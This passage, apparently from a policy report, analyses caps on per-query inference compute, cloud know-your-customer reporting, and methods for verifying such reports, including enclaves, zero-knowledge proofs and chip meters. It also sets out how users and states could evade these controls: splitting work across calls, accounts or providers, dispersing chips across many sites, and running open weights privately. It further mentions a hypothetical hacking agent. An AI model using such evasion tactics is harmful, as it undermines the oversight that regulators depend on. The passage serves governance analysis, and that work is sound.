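Choosing a unit is more awkward. Google lets users of its Gemini 3 models choose between minimal, low, medium and high thinking, so a declaration would have to translate each setting into a number. The same number of tokens also takes different amounts of compute on different models. By the 2N formula, 100,000 tokens take 2 × 10^16 FLOP on a model with 100 billion parameters and ten times as much on a model with a trillion. Declaring FLOP as well would solve this, but anyone could then divide the FLOP by the tokens and halve the result to learn roughly how many parameters the model uses, which many companies keep secret.

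The declaration would also need to cover attempts that the user never sees. A provider can run a model several times for one request and return only the best answer. If the declared budget covered only the attempt that produced that answer, it could understate the compute many times over.

If providers only had to disclose a maximum, they would have an incentive to declare a generous one to reduce the risk of exceeding it. Caparelli Piochi also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities at the maximum budget they deploy. A higher declared maximum would then make testing more expensive, giving providers a reason to keep the figure realistic. Testers would also know what budget to use instead of having to guess.

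Caparelli Piochi limits the proposal to models that a provider runs on infrastructure it controls. For open-weight models, he would require disclosure in the model card, a document that describes the model. The card can include a recommended budget, but anyone who downloads the weights can ignore it.

A per-call figure is also of little use for assessing agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, because the declared maximum is the same whether an agent makes one call or a thousand. Caparelli Piochi notes that a single task can involve hundreds of calls, and gives the hypothetical example of a hacking agent built on a model below the training threshold. The model scores below the level considered dangerous when tested alone at a standard budget, but as an agent it can make repeated calls to look for weak points, try out attacks and search for newly published software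 flaws.

He adds that total inference compute can far exceed training compute, though this is more likely when added up over all of a popular agent's users than for a single task.

### Limits that providers already impose

No government appears to have proposed a statutory cap on the compute used per query. Even a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to halt the development of superintelligence focuses on training. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare those above 10^22 FLOP.

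Providers nevertheless already limit their customers' use for commercial reasons. Ansari examined the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four count tokens for each request. Anthropic, for instance, returns a usage record with every response, showing how many tokens the model read, how many it wrote and how many of those it used for reasoning.

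These records only approximate the compute used on each query. Providers can store the intermediate results of processing a long document, a technique called caching, and skip that work when the customer sends the document again. Two requests with the same number of tokens can therefore take different amounts of compute. Providers record cached tokens separately, so a regulator could adjust for this.

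All four companies also set rate limits. At the time of Ansari's review, Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute. Its Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. OpenAI limited requests and tokens per minute and per day, with separate limits for each organisation and model. A customer who exceeds a limit gets an error message and has to try again later.

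Ansari classes rate limits as "currently deployable" and notes that changing the quotas requires no new infrastructure. The label means only that a commercial version exists, not that rate limits would work as a legal safeguard. Companies designed them for billing, preventing abuse and allocating hardware.

A limit per minute mainly slows a customer down. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and sends 10,000 input tokens with each, or 10 million in total. Sending them takes about five and a half hours at Anthropic's lowest limit and one minute at the Tier 4 limit. A customer who used the full allowance around the clock could send 43 million input tokens a day in the lowest tier and 14.4 billion in Tier 4.

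### A thousand calls under the cap

Suppose the law caps each call at 100,000 tokens. An agent could still use 5 million tokens on a job by making 50 calls, or 100 million by making 1,000. The user wouldn't have to do anything unusual, since agents normally work in a series of calls and carry information from one to the next.

Splitting a task across several calls can reduce performance if too little information passes from one call to the next. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores under the two harnesses suggest this, although those tests didn't cap tokens. Software that passes more of the needed information between calls would therefore weaken the cap.

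Repeated sampling doesn't require information to pass between calls, so a user can make 1,000 separate attempts at a proof and have a computer check each one. A cap on compute per call would therefore limit inference scaling least on problems with easily checked answers, where scaling tends to work best.

Lawmakers could apply the cap to something larger than a call. The table shows how different hypothetical caps would affect a job of 100 million tokens, made up of 1,000 calls that each use the full 100,000 tokens.

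| Cap | Effect on the job | How a user could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens per call | None | No need to |
| 10 million tokens per task | Stops it after 100 calls | Present it as ten tasks |
| 10 million tokens per account per month | Stops it after 100 calls that month | Use ten accounts |
| 10 million tokens per account per day | Stretches it over ten days | Wait, or use ten accounts |

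A cap per task comes closest to limiting how much compute a system uses on one problem, but a provider often can't tell where a task begins and ends. An agent running on a customer's own computer may send 1,000 requests with nothing to show that they belong together. If the provider runs the agent itself, it can count the compute used in the whole session, but the user can save the results and continue in a new one.

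Even a tester who wants to enforce a budget can make mistakes. Epoch AI's software, for example, used the wrong prices to calculate the cost of running GPT-6 Astra. A legal cap in dollars would have this problem whenever prices changed, and a cap in tokens would set the same limit for small and large models.

Caps per account are easier to apply, because the provider already knows which account sent each request, but users can evade them by opening more accounts. Ansari lists this tactic, known as a Sybil attack, among the threats from users. The providers in the review verify which account sent a request but do not fully check who is behind it. OpenAI's lowest paid tier required only $5 in payments, so ten accounts would cost $50. A provider could look for shared payment cards or require identity documents, which would make the tactic harder but also burden honest customers.

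A user can also split the work between companies. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are available through Anthropic, Amazon and Google. According to Ansari, the digital signatures Anthropic attaches to a model's reasoning are valid on all three platforms. A user might therefore be able to begin a task on one platform and continue it on another, and each company would see only its own share of the work. To cap the user's total, the companies would have to pool their records.

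Ansari rates how well rate limits would work against attackers with different resources and roles, such as a user or the company running the model. Rate limiting applies to six combinations of resources and role, and Ansari judges it adequate against two and partly effective against four. These ratings are Ansari's own judgement, and Ansari didn't test rate limits against real attackers.

### The burden on legitimate users

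A company with 500 programmers, each using 200,000 tokens a day, would use 100 million tokens a day, as much as the 1,000-call agent. If the company has a single account, the daily total wouldn't show whether hundreds of people were doing small jobs or one agent was doing a large one. A cap of 1 million tokens a day would severely restrict the agent, but it would also leave the company with enough tokens for only five of its programmers.

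Separate limits for organisations and individuals would help, but attackers can register organisations too. They may also need much less compute than a legitimate business, and if one compute-intensive answer is enough, a cap that allows ordinary business use may never affect them.

The type of work doesn't always separate the two groups either. A security team looking for vulnerabilities in its own software may send much the same requests as a criminal looking for them in someone else's. Mathematicians working on open problems need many attempts, most of which fail. Long projects also use more compute in total, so a per-task cap would restrict a month of routine programming before it restricted a short burst of very intense reasoning.

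Lawmakers could exempt approved customers, but someone would then have to verify who those customers are and what they are doing, and the scheme would start to resemble a licence to use AI. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs, because queries reveal what people use the model for.

Any fixed cap would also become less effective over time because, as Ansari points out, more efficient models need less compute to reach the same capability. If the compute needed for a dangerous task fell tenfold, lawmakers would have to cut the cap tenfold to keep the same protection. The lower cap would also rule out legitimate work that still needed the old amount of compute.

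Temporary limits on particular accounts look more practical. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, allows the company to slow, suspend or end a customer's access. A daily limit that stretches a suspicious job from one day to ten gives the provider time to investigate, but only if it has already noticed the account.

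## What could cloud providers report about inference, and what would it show?

Caps on queries are easy to get around, partly because a provider often can't tell which queries belong to one task. Compute providers have less detailed information, but they can collect it without tracking queries. They know which customer rented which chips and for how long, because they bill for it. A law could require them to report some of this, and officials would learn who runs AI on a large scale without reading anyone's prompts. We assume for now that every provider and customer reports honestly.

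### Four roles for compute providers

Governments already use private companies as intermediaries. Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and airlines have to verify passengers' identities. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers could do similar work for AI regulators, in four roles:

- As securers, they would protect data centres and the models inside them from theft and attack.
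- As record keepers, they would retain high-level data on who used how much compute.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of what customers claim to be doing.
- As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues would often have cloud providers keep their records and release them to a government only when a law or warrant requires it. Providers would routinely report some activities, such as very large training runs.

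They concentrate on training, but the same roles apply to deployed models. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, point out that most large deployments run on cloud companies' hardware. If someone misuses an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, but a cloud company hosting the misused copy may be able to trace the customer and shut that copy down. Records of which customers rented which hardware would make this much faster.

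### Working out what the chips are doing

A provider can make a fair guess at a customer's activity without reading any code. Heim and colleagues say a leading training run in 2024 would have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. A service that answers users should look different, because it constantly exchanges data with the internet and its load rises and falls through the day. Power use over time may also help distinguish training from inference. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that companies like theirs often already collect such data to improve how their services run.

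Researchers have trained software to classify workloads from this kind of data. In one study, it distinguished AI workloads with ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that a commercial cloud would match this, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes are passed on to a regulator. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 workloads, 100 of which are large-scale inference, and the software misclassifies 5% of each group. It would correctly flag 95 workloads and wrongly flag 495. Heim and colleagues would therefore start with the few customers with enough hardware to matter, ask them what they are running, and use the software to check their answers.

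Estimating the size of a workload is easier. The provider can use the hardware method that the EU allows for training compute, with an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved). This method needs only billing data, but customers also pay for chips that sit idle. Counters on the chips, memory traffic and power readings can bring the estimate closer to what the customer used.

None of these measurements identifies the model. A provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to find out which model was running, and cloud contracts generally forbid that. Technical methods that let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else are still immature.

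### Customer checks and the American cloud rule

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require providers to check the identity of any customer whose compute use passed a threshold. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. The provider would record the customer's registration details, its directors, the people who ultimately own or control it, and its general purpose in renting the chips. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to finish the checks. A customer who reached 100% without passing them would lose access.

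Egan and Heim left inference outside their proposal, and its design fits training better. A training run ends with a final total, while an inference service keeps running and will eventually pass any fixed threshold. For example, 1,000 chips, each running at 30% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 100 chips take more than ten years. A threshold for inference must therefore cover a set period, such as a month.

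Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or clearly more. Inference customers are less likely to divide so clearly, because their compute use can grow gradually as a service gains users. Another difficulty, according to Ansari, is that checks for training apply to large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. The cloud company may know only the start-up that rents its chips, not the start-up's customers who send the requests.

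In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces this requirement to a January 2021 executive order on malicious hacking. Providers would also have had to report dealings with foreigners that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for such hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). This reporting requirement came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. According to another law firm, Baker Botts, providers would also have had to certify their identity checks every year and answer for their foreign resellers' compliance.

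The identity checks would have applied to foreign customers of any size. Heim and colleagues cite criticism that the checks would do little against hackers, harm privacy, and make American clouds less competitive. The government would not have learned from either duty how much inference anyone was running, and neither applied to American customers.

The rule was still only a proposal more than a year later. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not yet enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, although the 2021 order was from his own first term. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued a policy on chip exports that, like the proposed rule, is about training. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) explains that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips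 to a foreign cloud provider if it knows the provider will use them to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

### What an inference report could contain

A report on inference could be short, and providers already have most of the information it would contain. *Deployment Corrections* says that reporting each customer's compute use would take them no extra work.

| Entry | Source | What it leaves open |
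|---|---|---|
| Customer | Identity checks and billing | Who the customer's own users are |
| Chip-hours, by type of chip | Billing | How hard the chips were working |
| Region | The provider's hardware records | Where the users are |
| Model served | The customer, or the provider if it hosts the model itself | Which tools and scaffold the model has |
| Period | Billing | Short bursts of heavy use |

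The hardest thing for a cloud provider to report is which model is running. A company that sells access to models it hosts knows this and already counts the tokens for each request, but a company that only rents out chips has to ask its customers. *Deployment Corrections* suggests that customers could be required to register a model before running it at scale, but warns that this would probably be hard to verify and enforce.

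The report should also give the largest number of chips in use at any one time, because a monthly total doesn't show this. A total of 7.2 million chip-hours could mean 10,000 chips running all month or 300,000 running for one day, and the second would be more worrying if the customer were launching a cyberattack. Heim and colleagues likewise want providers to estimate both the rate of compute use and the total.

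### One month on 10,000 chips

Suppose a provider reports that one customer used 10,000 chips for inference throughout a 30-day month. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an NVIDIA H100, and the customer achieves 30% of it. There are 2,592,000 seconds in the month, so the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

If the customer was running the earlier example model, with 100 billion parameters, each token took 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The chips therefore handled about 39 trillion tokens, including those the model read as well as those it wrote. The customer could have used them in very different ways:

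| Type of use | Tokens each | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 1,000 | 39 billion |
| Long agent jobs | 1 million | 39 million |
| Very large tasks | 1 billion | 39,000 |

The report would look the same in all three cases.

The total does show how much AI the customer can run at once. The chips handle 15 million tokens per second. If each copy of the model works at 50 tokens per second, that is enough for 300,000 copies, or for 30,000 copies working ten times as fast. Heim and colleagues also link inference compute to the number and speed of copies, and argue that for a model capable of causing harm, both could increase the risk. Ord calls the number of copies a key figure for AI governance because it affects how much a new model can change on the day it is ready. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model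 could run millions of copies of it. Regular reports would let a government see that capacity grow.

The total is much less informative about the hardest problem the customer can solve. One billion-token task takes about 185 chip-hours, or about a day on eight chips, which is less than 0.003% of the month's compute. If its answer is easy to check, those tokens could be enough for thousands of attempts and produce a result that no short chat would. A customer who ran only that task would barely show up in the provider's figures, while one who ran 39 billion chats would be among the largest, even if all the chats were simple.

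The conversion from chip-hours to tokens is also imprecise. At 10% utilisation the customer would have handled 13 trillion tokens, and at 60% it would have handled 78 trillion. A model a tenth of the size would raise the original figure to 390 trillion. Without knowing which model ran and the chips' approximate utilisation, an official could misestimate the number of tokens by a factor of ten or more.

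The total also doesn't separate inference from training. Training takes three times as much compute per token, so the same chips could have trained the example model on 13 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion in its original training run. To find out which happened, an official has to rely on the customer's declaration and the provider's classification.

### Reach in the AI Act

European law already treats reach, meaning how widely people use a model, as a reason for closer oversight. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Another is the number of registered end users.

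Compute is a poor substitute for these counts. Suppose 10,000 businesses each use a million tokens a month on the example model. Together they need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP a month, and fewer than three of the 10,000 chips could supply that. A model could therefore meet the Annex XIII presumption while using too little compute to appear in any report on large customers. The region entry wouldn't help much either, since a data centre in Ireland can serve businesses in Brazil.

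A company could also spend all 39 trillion tokens on its own research and have no outside users. It would not appear in a count of registered users, but it would rank near the top in a compute report. This is probably the best argument for collecting both, because a developer running hundreds of thousands of copies of a model internally could have a large effect before releasing anything.

Annex XIII lists separate criteria for capability, such as test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. That is sensible, since neither the number of users nor chip-hours measures capability. A widely used model may be weak, but a flaw in it can still affect millions of people.

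### Where to set the line

*Deployment Corrections* gives an example of a reporting threshold that covers new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. With the same chips and utilisation as before, that comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 12 trillion tokens on the example model. The threshold would identify a new company that suddenly began running AI at scale, which a government could reasonably want to know. But a customer could run nearly 12,000 tasks of a billion tokens each before reaching it.

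Executive Order 14110 set a much higher hardware threshold. It required companies to report computing clusters that had fast network connections between chips and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, so companies would not have had to report a cluster of 10,000.

Lowering the reporting threshold enough to cover a single billion-token task would mean reporting anyone who rented eight chips for a day. University groups and small companies do that routinely, and the few reports of interest would be hard to find among theirs. Egan and Heim also expect low costs because only a handful of customers would qualify, which would no longer be true. For banking, where the rules cover almost everyone, they cite an estimate that American institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

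A threshold should also apply to a customer's total across all providers. Large customers often use several clouds for ordinary business reasons. If the threshold is 5,000 chips and a company rents 3,000 from each of four providers, none of them has to report it, even though the company has 12,000. Providers could report smaller amounts to a regulator, which would add them up using a shared identifier such as a tax number. Providers could also share this information directly, but Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

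### Developers with their own data centres

Some of the largest users of inference compute don't rent it. Google builds data centres for its own products, and a rule that covered only cloud customers would miss the compute those products use. Heim and colleagues therefore count a company that supplies its own chips as a compute provider, and say it shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by calling the work internal. Applying the rules to internal use may require new legal authority in the US. Egan and Heim doubted that the 2021 order behind the cloud rule covered companies' use of their own hardware.

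A developer that runs its own model on its own chips could, if it reported honestly, supply better information than an ordinary cloud provider. It knows the model, the number of tokens and how much of the work is internal. It could also split its report into training, research and serving customers, while an ordinary cloud provider could only guess at that split.

The drawback is that there is no independent party between the developer and the regulator. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem when a developer has close financial ties to its cloud provider, as OpenAI has had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, because both companies gain from fast progress. To address this, they suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections, and rules to keep compute providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

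### Privacy and trade secrets

Usage reports reveal less than prompts do, but companies have reasons to object to them. A rival who saw a company's monthly chip-hours could work out when it launched a product and how fast it was growing. If the reports also included token counts, the rival could estimate the model's size, as with declared budgets.

Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of this information and have policies for protecting it. They would limit the scheme to high-level data and a small number of corporate customers, and they note that Europe's data protection law restricts information about companies less than information about people. This answers much of the concern about large developers. The reply is weaker for identity checks, since Egan and Heim would collect the home addresses and dates of birth of a company's owners and key staff. A lower threshold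 would also weaken it by bringing in small firms, whose usage may reflect the work of one or two people. Heim and colleagues also accept that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data.

They also propose limiting what a government receives by having providers send anonymous totals, or name a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Both options would protect trade secrets but make an inference report much less useful. Anonymous totals show how fast inference is growing but not which customers are responsible. Reports triggered by suspicion leave out a lawful company that has quietly begun running 300,000 copies of a new model. A confidential report to one regulator, naming only the largest customers, would keep that information while hiding it from competitors.

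Foreign customers also worry about what the US government will do with the data. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the US because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. American providers that had to report on European customers could face the same legal challenge. Heim and colleagues suggest that if the customer's country is an ally, providers instead report to that country's government, which could then share some of the information with the US.

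## Could inference reports be verified, and what would escape them?

Companies have reasons to misreport how much inference they run. A cloud customer may want to stay below a reporting threshold, and a developer may want to hide how many copies of an unreleased model it is running. Providers may also be tempted to misreport which model they are running for commercial reasons. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that a provider can quietly serve a smaller model than it advertises, or a more heavily compressed copy, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect.

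To check a report, an inspector would need evidence that the named model did the work, that it used the stated amount of compute, that the chips were in the stated place, and that the company left nothing out. Omissions are the hardest to detect, because every entry in a report can be true even if the company leaves out a second building full of chips.

One way to look for omissions is to compare a company's reports with the number of chips it has. With 10,000 chips, its declared training, inference and idle time should add up to 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. But the total can be right even if the categories are wrong. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its own data centre for inference when the whole facility is working on one large training run. A rule aimed at inference would instead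 tempt developers to label inference as training.

### Bills and workload patterns

Billing records are the easiest evidence to audit. When a customer rents chips, an auditor can compare the provider's invoices with the customer's accounts, and the two companies would have to collude to falsify both. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable today, but notes that each provider's records cover only its own services and don't include chips a company owns.

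For those chips, the auditor could check the electricity meter. Power use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does, but it can't distinguish AI from other heavy workloads such as climate simulation. Ansari adds that no published study has measured how often attempts to detect training from power use raise false alarms.

Software that classifies workloads could help check whether workloads declared as inference really were inference. But according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and the classifiers become less accurate when a job runs across several providers.

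*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a physical check that would be harder to evade. Inspectors would put chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inference would still work because text answers need little bandwidth, but the groups couldn't exchange the large updates that a distributed training run requires.

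### Running a sample again

None of this shows which model produced an answer. An auditor who has the weights can test that by running the same prompt again, although two runs of the same model may differ slightly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them.

*DiFR* (2025) deals with this statistically. The auditor runs the claimed model, scores how closely each token in the provider's answer matches what that model should have produced, and combines the scores over many tokens. The wrong weights or settings should cause larger discrepancies than the small ones expected from rounding.

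*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) instead reproduces outputs exactly on NVIDIA hardware. The provider has to record details including the exact weights and, with standard software, how many requests it processed together. The method excludes software that uses floating-point atomic functions, which can add numbers in an unpredictable order. With everything else fixed, rounding is evidence of which software the provider ran and how it grouped requests, because changing either can alter the output.

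The auditor can recheck a random sample of records instead of repeating all the work. If 1% of a provider's records are false, a sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one false record. Sampling is therefore useful against a large operator that misreports a share of its logged work, but it can't detect work that the operator never logged.

The auditor also needs access to the weights, which companies guard closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes rerunning samples in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, but calls such a facility "a tall order".

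### Enclaves and mathematical proofs

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, may reduce the need for that trust. It is a part of a processor, isolated from the rest of the machine, that can sign a statement of what code it is running (attestation).

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses an enclave for spot checks. The provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers, along with digital fingerprints of those numbers. The customer picks a block, and the enclave recomputes it and compares the result with what the provider saved. If the provider swapped the model or made up the answer, the two won't match.

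An enclave could also run the whole model and attest to every answer. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips support this kind of computing, but Ansari found that none of the four companies in the September 2026 review offered attestation through its model API. Ansari thinks they could within two or three years, and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. A very well-resourced operator might still compromise the signing keys. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the enclave, so a company with 100 attested chips in one hall could run another 1,000 without attestation in the next.

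A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and checking takes little computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* identifies producing the proof as the bottleneck, and warns that speeding up one step of the calculation may reduce the total time only slightly.

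Wang (2026) reports in *NanoZK* that proving one forward pass of GPT-2 Small in a single piece involves more than a billion constraints, the equations that the proof has to satisfy. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, and the example model, with 100 billion, is about 800 times larger. Wang's system proves each layer separately and links the proofs in a chain, which greatly reduces the memory needed at any one time. For leading models, though, Ansari puts the overhead at orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable, and places proofs among the methods that need roughly five to ten years of research.

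### Meters on the chip

Proofs and enclaves mainly establish which model ran. Chip makers could build a meter into the hardware to show how much compute it used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that attaches a verifiable receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The receipts accumulate as results pass from chip to chip. Their main purpose is to total the FLOP used to produce a model's weights, but they could also cover its outputs.

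*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that an operator could keep an earlier job's compute out of the count by passing off its results as data from outside the system. One remedy is to delay the chips' use of outside data, possibly for months. A developer might accept that delay for a training set, but a chatbot has to process prompts soon after users send them.

NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track operations. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the easiest for a determined operator to defeat, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and software can access them. A more secure design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so the chip has room for them.

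The obstacle is the time needed to develop and deploy chips with meters, since no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then about four years for the chips to spread widely enough. If work began in late 2026, they would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034, though many older chips without meters might still be in use.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

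Ansari's September review covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference: six that monitor it, seven that verify claims about it and seven that restrict it. It gives each mechanism one of four readiness ratings.

| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Token counts, account identity, rate limits |
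| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Enclave attestation, logs of which parts of a model handle each request |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, for perhaps five to ten years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, hardware-backed certificates for each answer |
| Speculative | An academic idea with no production version | 1 | Energy metering for each request |

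Ansari then considers who might try to defeat the mechanisms. The adversary may be the developer that trained the model, the deployer that runs it, a user, or a fine-tuner who modifies it. Each can have low, medium or high capability, with states at the top. Ansari rates every mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against each of these 12 combinations. The next table counts the adequate ratings out of 20.

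| Adversary's capability | Developer | Deployer | User | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The counts for developers and fine-tuners are low partly because many of the mechanisms don't apply to them. The deployer matters most for inference reports because it produces the records. Ansari rates nine mechanisms as adequate against a weak deployer. Against a state, Ansari rates none as adequate, 17 as inadequate, and three as partial: enclave attestation, digital signatures on a model's requests to use tools, and rate limits.

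This is because a state can run models on its own infrastructure, where no commercial platform's logs, filters or quotas apply. The partial rating for rate limits therefore also looks too high. A state with enough data centres of its own can reach commercial scale without a platform, contrary to Ansari's argument that even a state has to go through one.

Ansari rates zero-knowledge proofs as inadequate even against a weak deployer because the rating is based on what companies currently offer, and none of the companies in the review offers them. The rating doesn't mean that a weak deployer could forge such a proof.

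A mechanism's usefulness also depends on who is in charge. Ansari counts seven primary tools for a national regulator and ten for a cloud platform that sets rules for its own customers, but only one for companies regulating themselves. Enclave attestation is a supporting tool under national law but a primary one under an international agreement, because the countries could create a shared authority to check the signatures.

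All these ratings are one author's judgements. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and was one level more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when weighted to penalise small disagreements less, and 0.53 unweighted. Ansari warns that a single changed rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. The raters agreed about enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, but nobody re-rated the adversary matrix.

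Some entries in the matrix are puzzling because they rate a mechanism as more effective against a more capable adversary. Token accounting goes from inadequate against a weak deployer to partly effective against a medium one, and enclave attestation goes from partial to adequate. Ansari also chose the harsher rating when in doubt, which lowers the counts, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The zero for states is more convincing, because states can do without other people's platforms.

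### Undeclared chips and foreign data centres

An inspector can apply these methods only to chips that are known to exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring declared chips can't rule out work in secret data centres. To find those, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests examining suppliers' records, studying satellite and infrared images, and inspecting suspect sites. It also suggests that inspectors could check data centre designs for hidden rooms that might hold undeclared chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities.

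National borders create another gap, even when nobody is hiding anything. As Ansari points out, a user in one country may send a request to a provider based in a second, which runs it in a third on chips from a company in a fourth. The provider's logs record where it accepted and routed the request, but they don't prove which machine ran it. A national regulator also has little power over a foreign provider that doesn't sell in its territory.

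The closest precedent Ansari cites is the anti-money-laundering system, which took 30 years to build and covers more than 200 jurisdictions. It copes with cross-border evasion only because international bodies set common standards, review each country's performance and share intelligence. Ansari expects that inference monitoring without similar coordination would face the same evasion, with no way to respond.

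### Why inference is easier to disperse

When thousands of chips train a large model together, they must exchange updates constantly. Inference needs much less coordination. If a model fits on a few chips, those chips can answer requests without communicating with any others, so the 128-chip groups described above could still run it.

The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could therefore run 300,000 copies of the model whether they sat in one building or were divided among 1,250 sites with eight chips each. Each small site would run 240 copies and look much like an ordinary company's server room.

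Ansari names Petals and Bittensor among the decentralised networks that spread inference across computers with different owners, so that several machines may share the work on a single request. There may be no single company that could file a report, although a regulator might still be able to identify and monitor the network.

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody bills for the tokens, checks the user's identity or keeps a log that others can see. The owner can also modify the weights, which then no longer match the original model's fingerprint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that checks centred on AI chips would fail if thousands of consumer devices could train models together effectively. Inference with small models may already escape such checks on a single consumer device.

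Efficiency gains make dispersal easier, and they erode a fixed reporting threshold just as they erode a fixed cap. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. If inference compute fell at the same rate, a job that takes 1,000 chips today would take 37 in three years. The prices that Ruiloba Portilla tracked fell much faster, though prices reflect more than compute.

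### Does heavy use still need many chips?

A defender of inference reporting can reply that running 300,000 copies of the example model takes about 10,000 chips even if they are dispersed, and someone has to buy, power and maintain them. Managing 1,250 sites is also harder than managing one.

This reply is strong for activities that depend on large amounts of inference, such as a vast disinformation campaign or a developer using AI to do most of its research. The operator would either rent from large providers, which keep records, or leave traces in chip sales and electricity use. Efficiency gains mean the same work needs fewer chips each year, but at any given time, running more copies still takes more chips.

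The reply is weak for someone who needs only a few answers. One server with eight chips could finish about 31 of the earlier billion-token tasks in a month. At the earlier estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, each task would cost about $140. Even thousands of these tasks would stay below the example reporting threshold in *Deployment Corrections*.

Officials could monitor the content of inference instead of its volume. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes running classifiers over all prompts, tool use and outputs on monitored chips to detect forbidden research. This might catch a small but dangerous job that wouldn't stand out in a monthly total. However, it would require scanning everyone's requests, and it wouldn't cover private servers.

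How much this gap matters depends on which models people can run privately. Someone without the weights of a leading closed model must send every request through its developer or a cloud partner. That company may not realise what the requests add up to, but investigators can examine its logs later. Developers and governments that hold the weights can run the same task on their own machines without involving anyone else.

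Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. Ansari cites research suggesting that these models are catching up with the leading closed ones, which would widen the gap in reporting. Regulators cannot add a meter to copies that people have already downloaded, so a check to keep a dangerous model out of circulation has to happen before release.

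## How would a trigger based on capability tests work?
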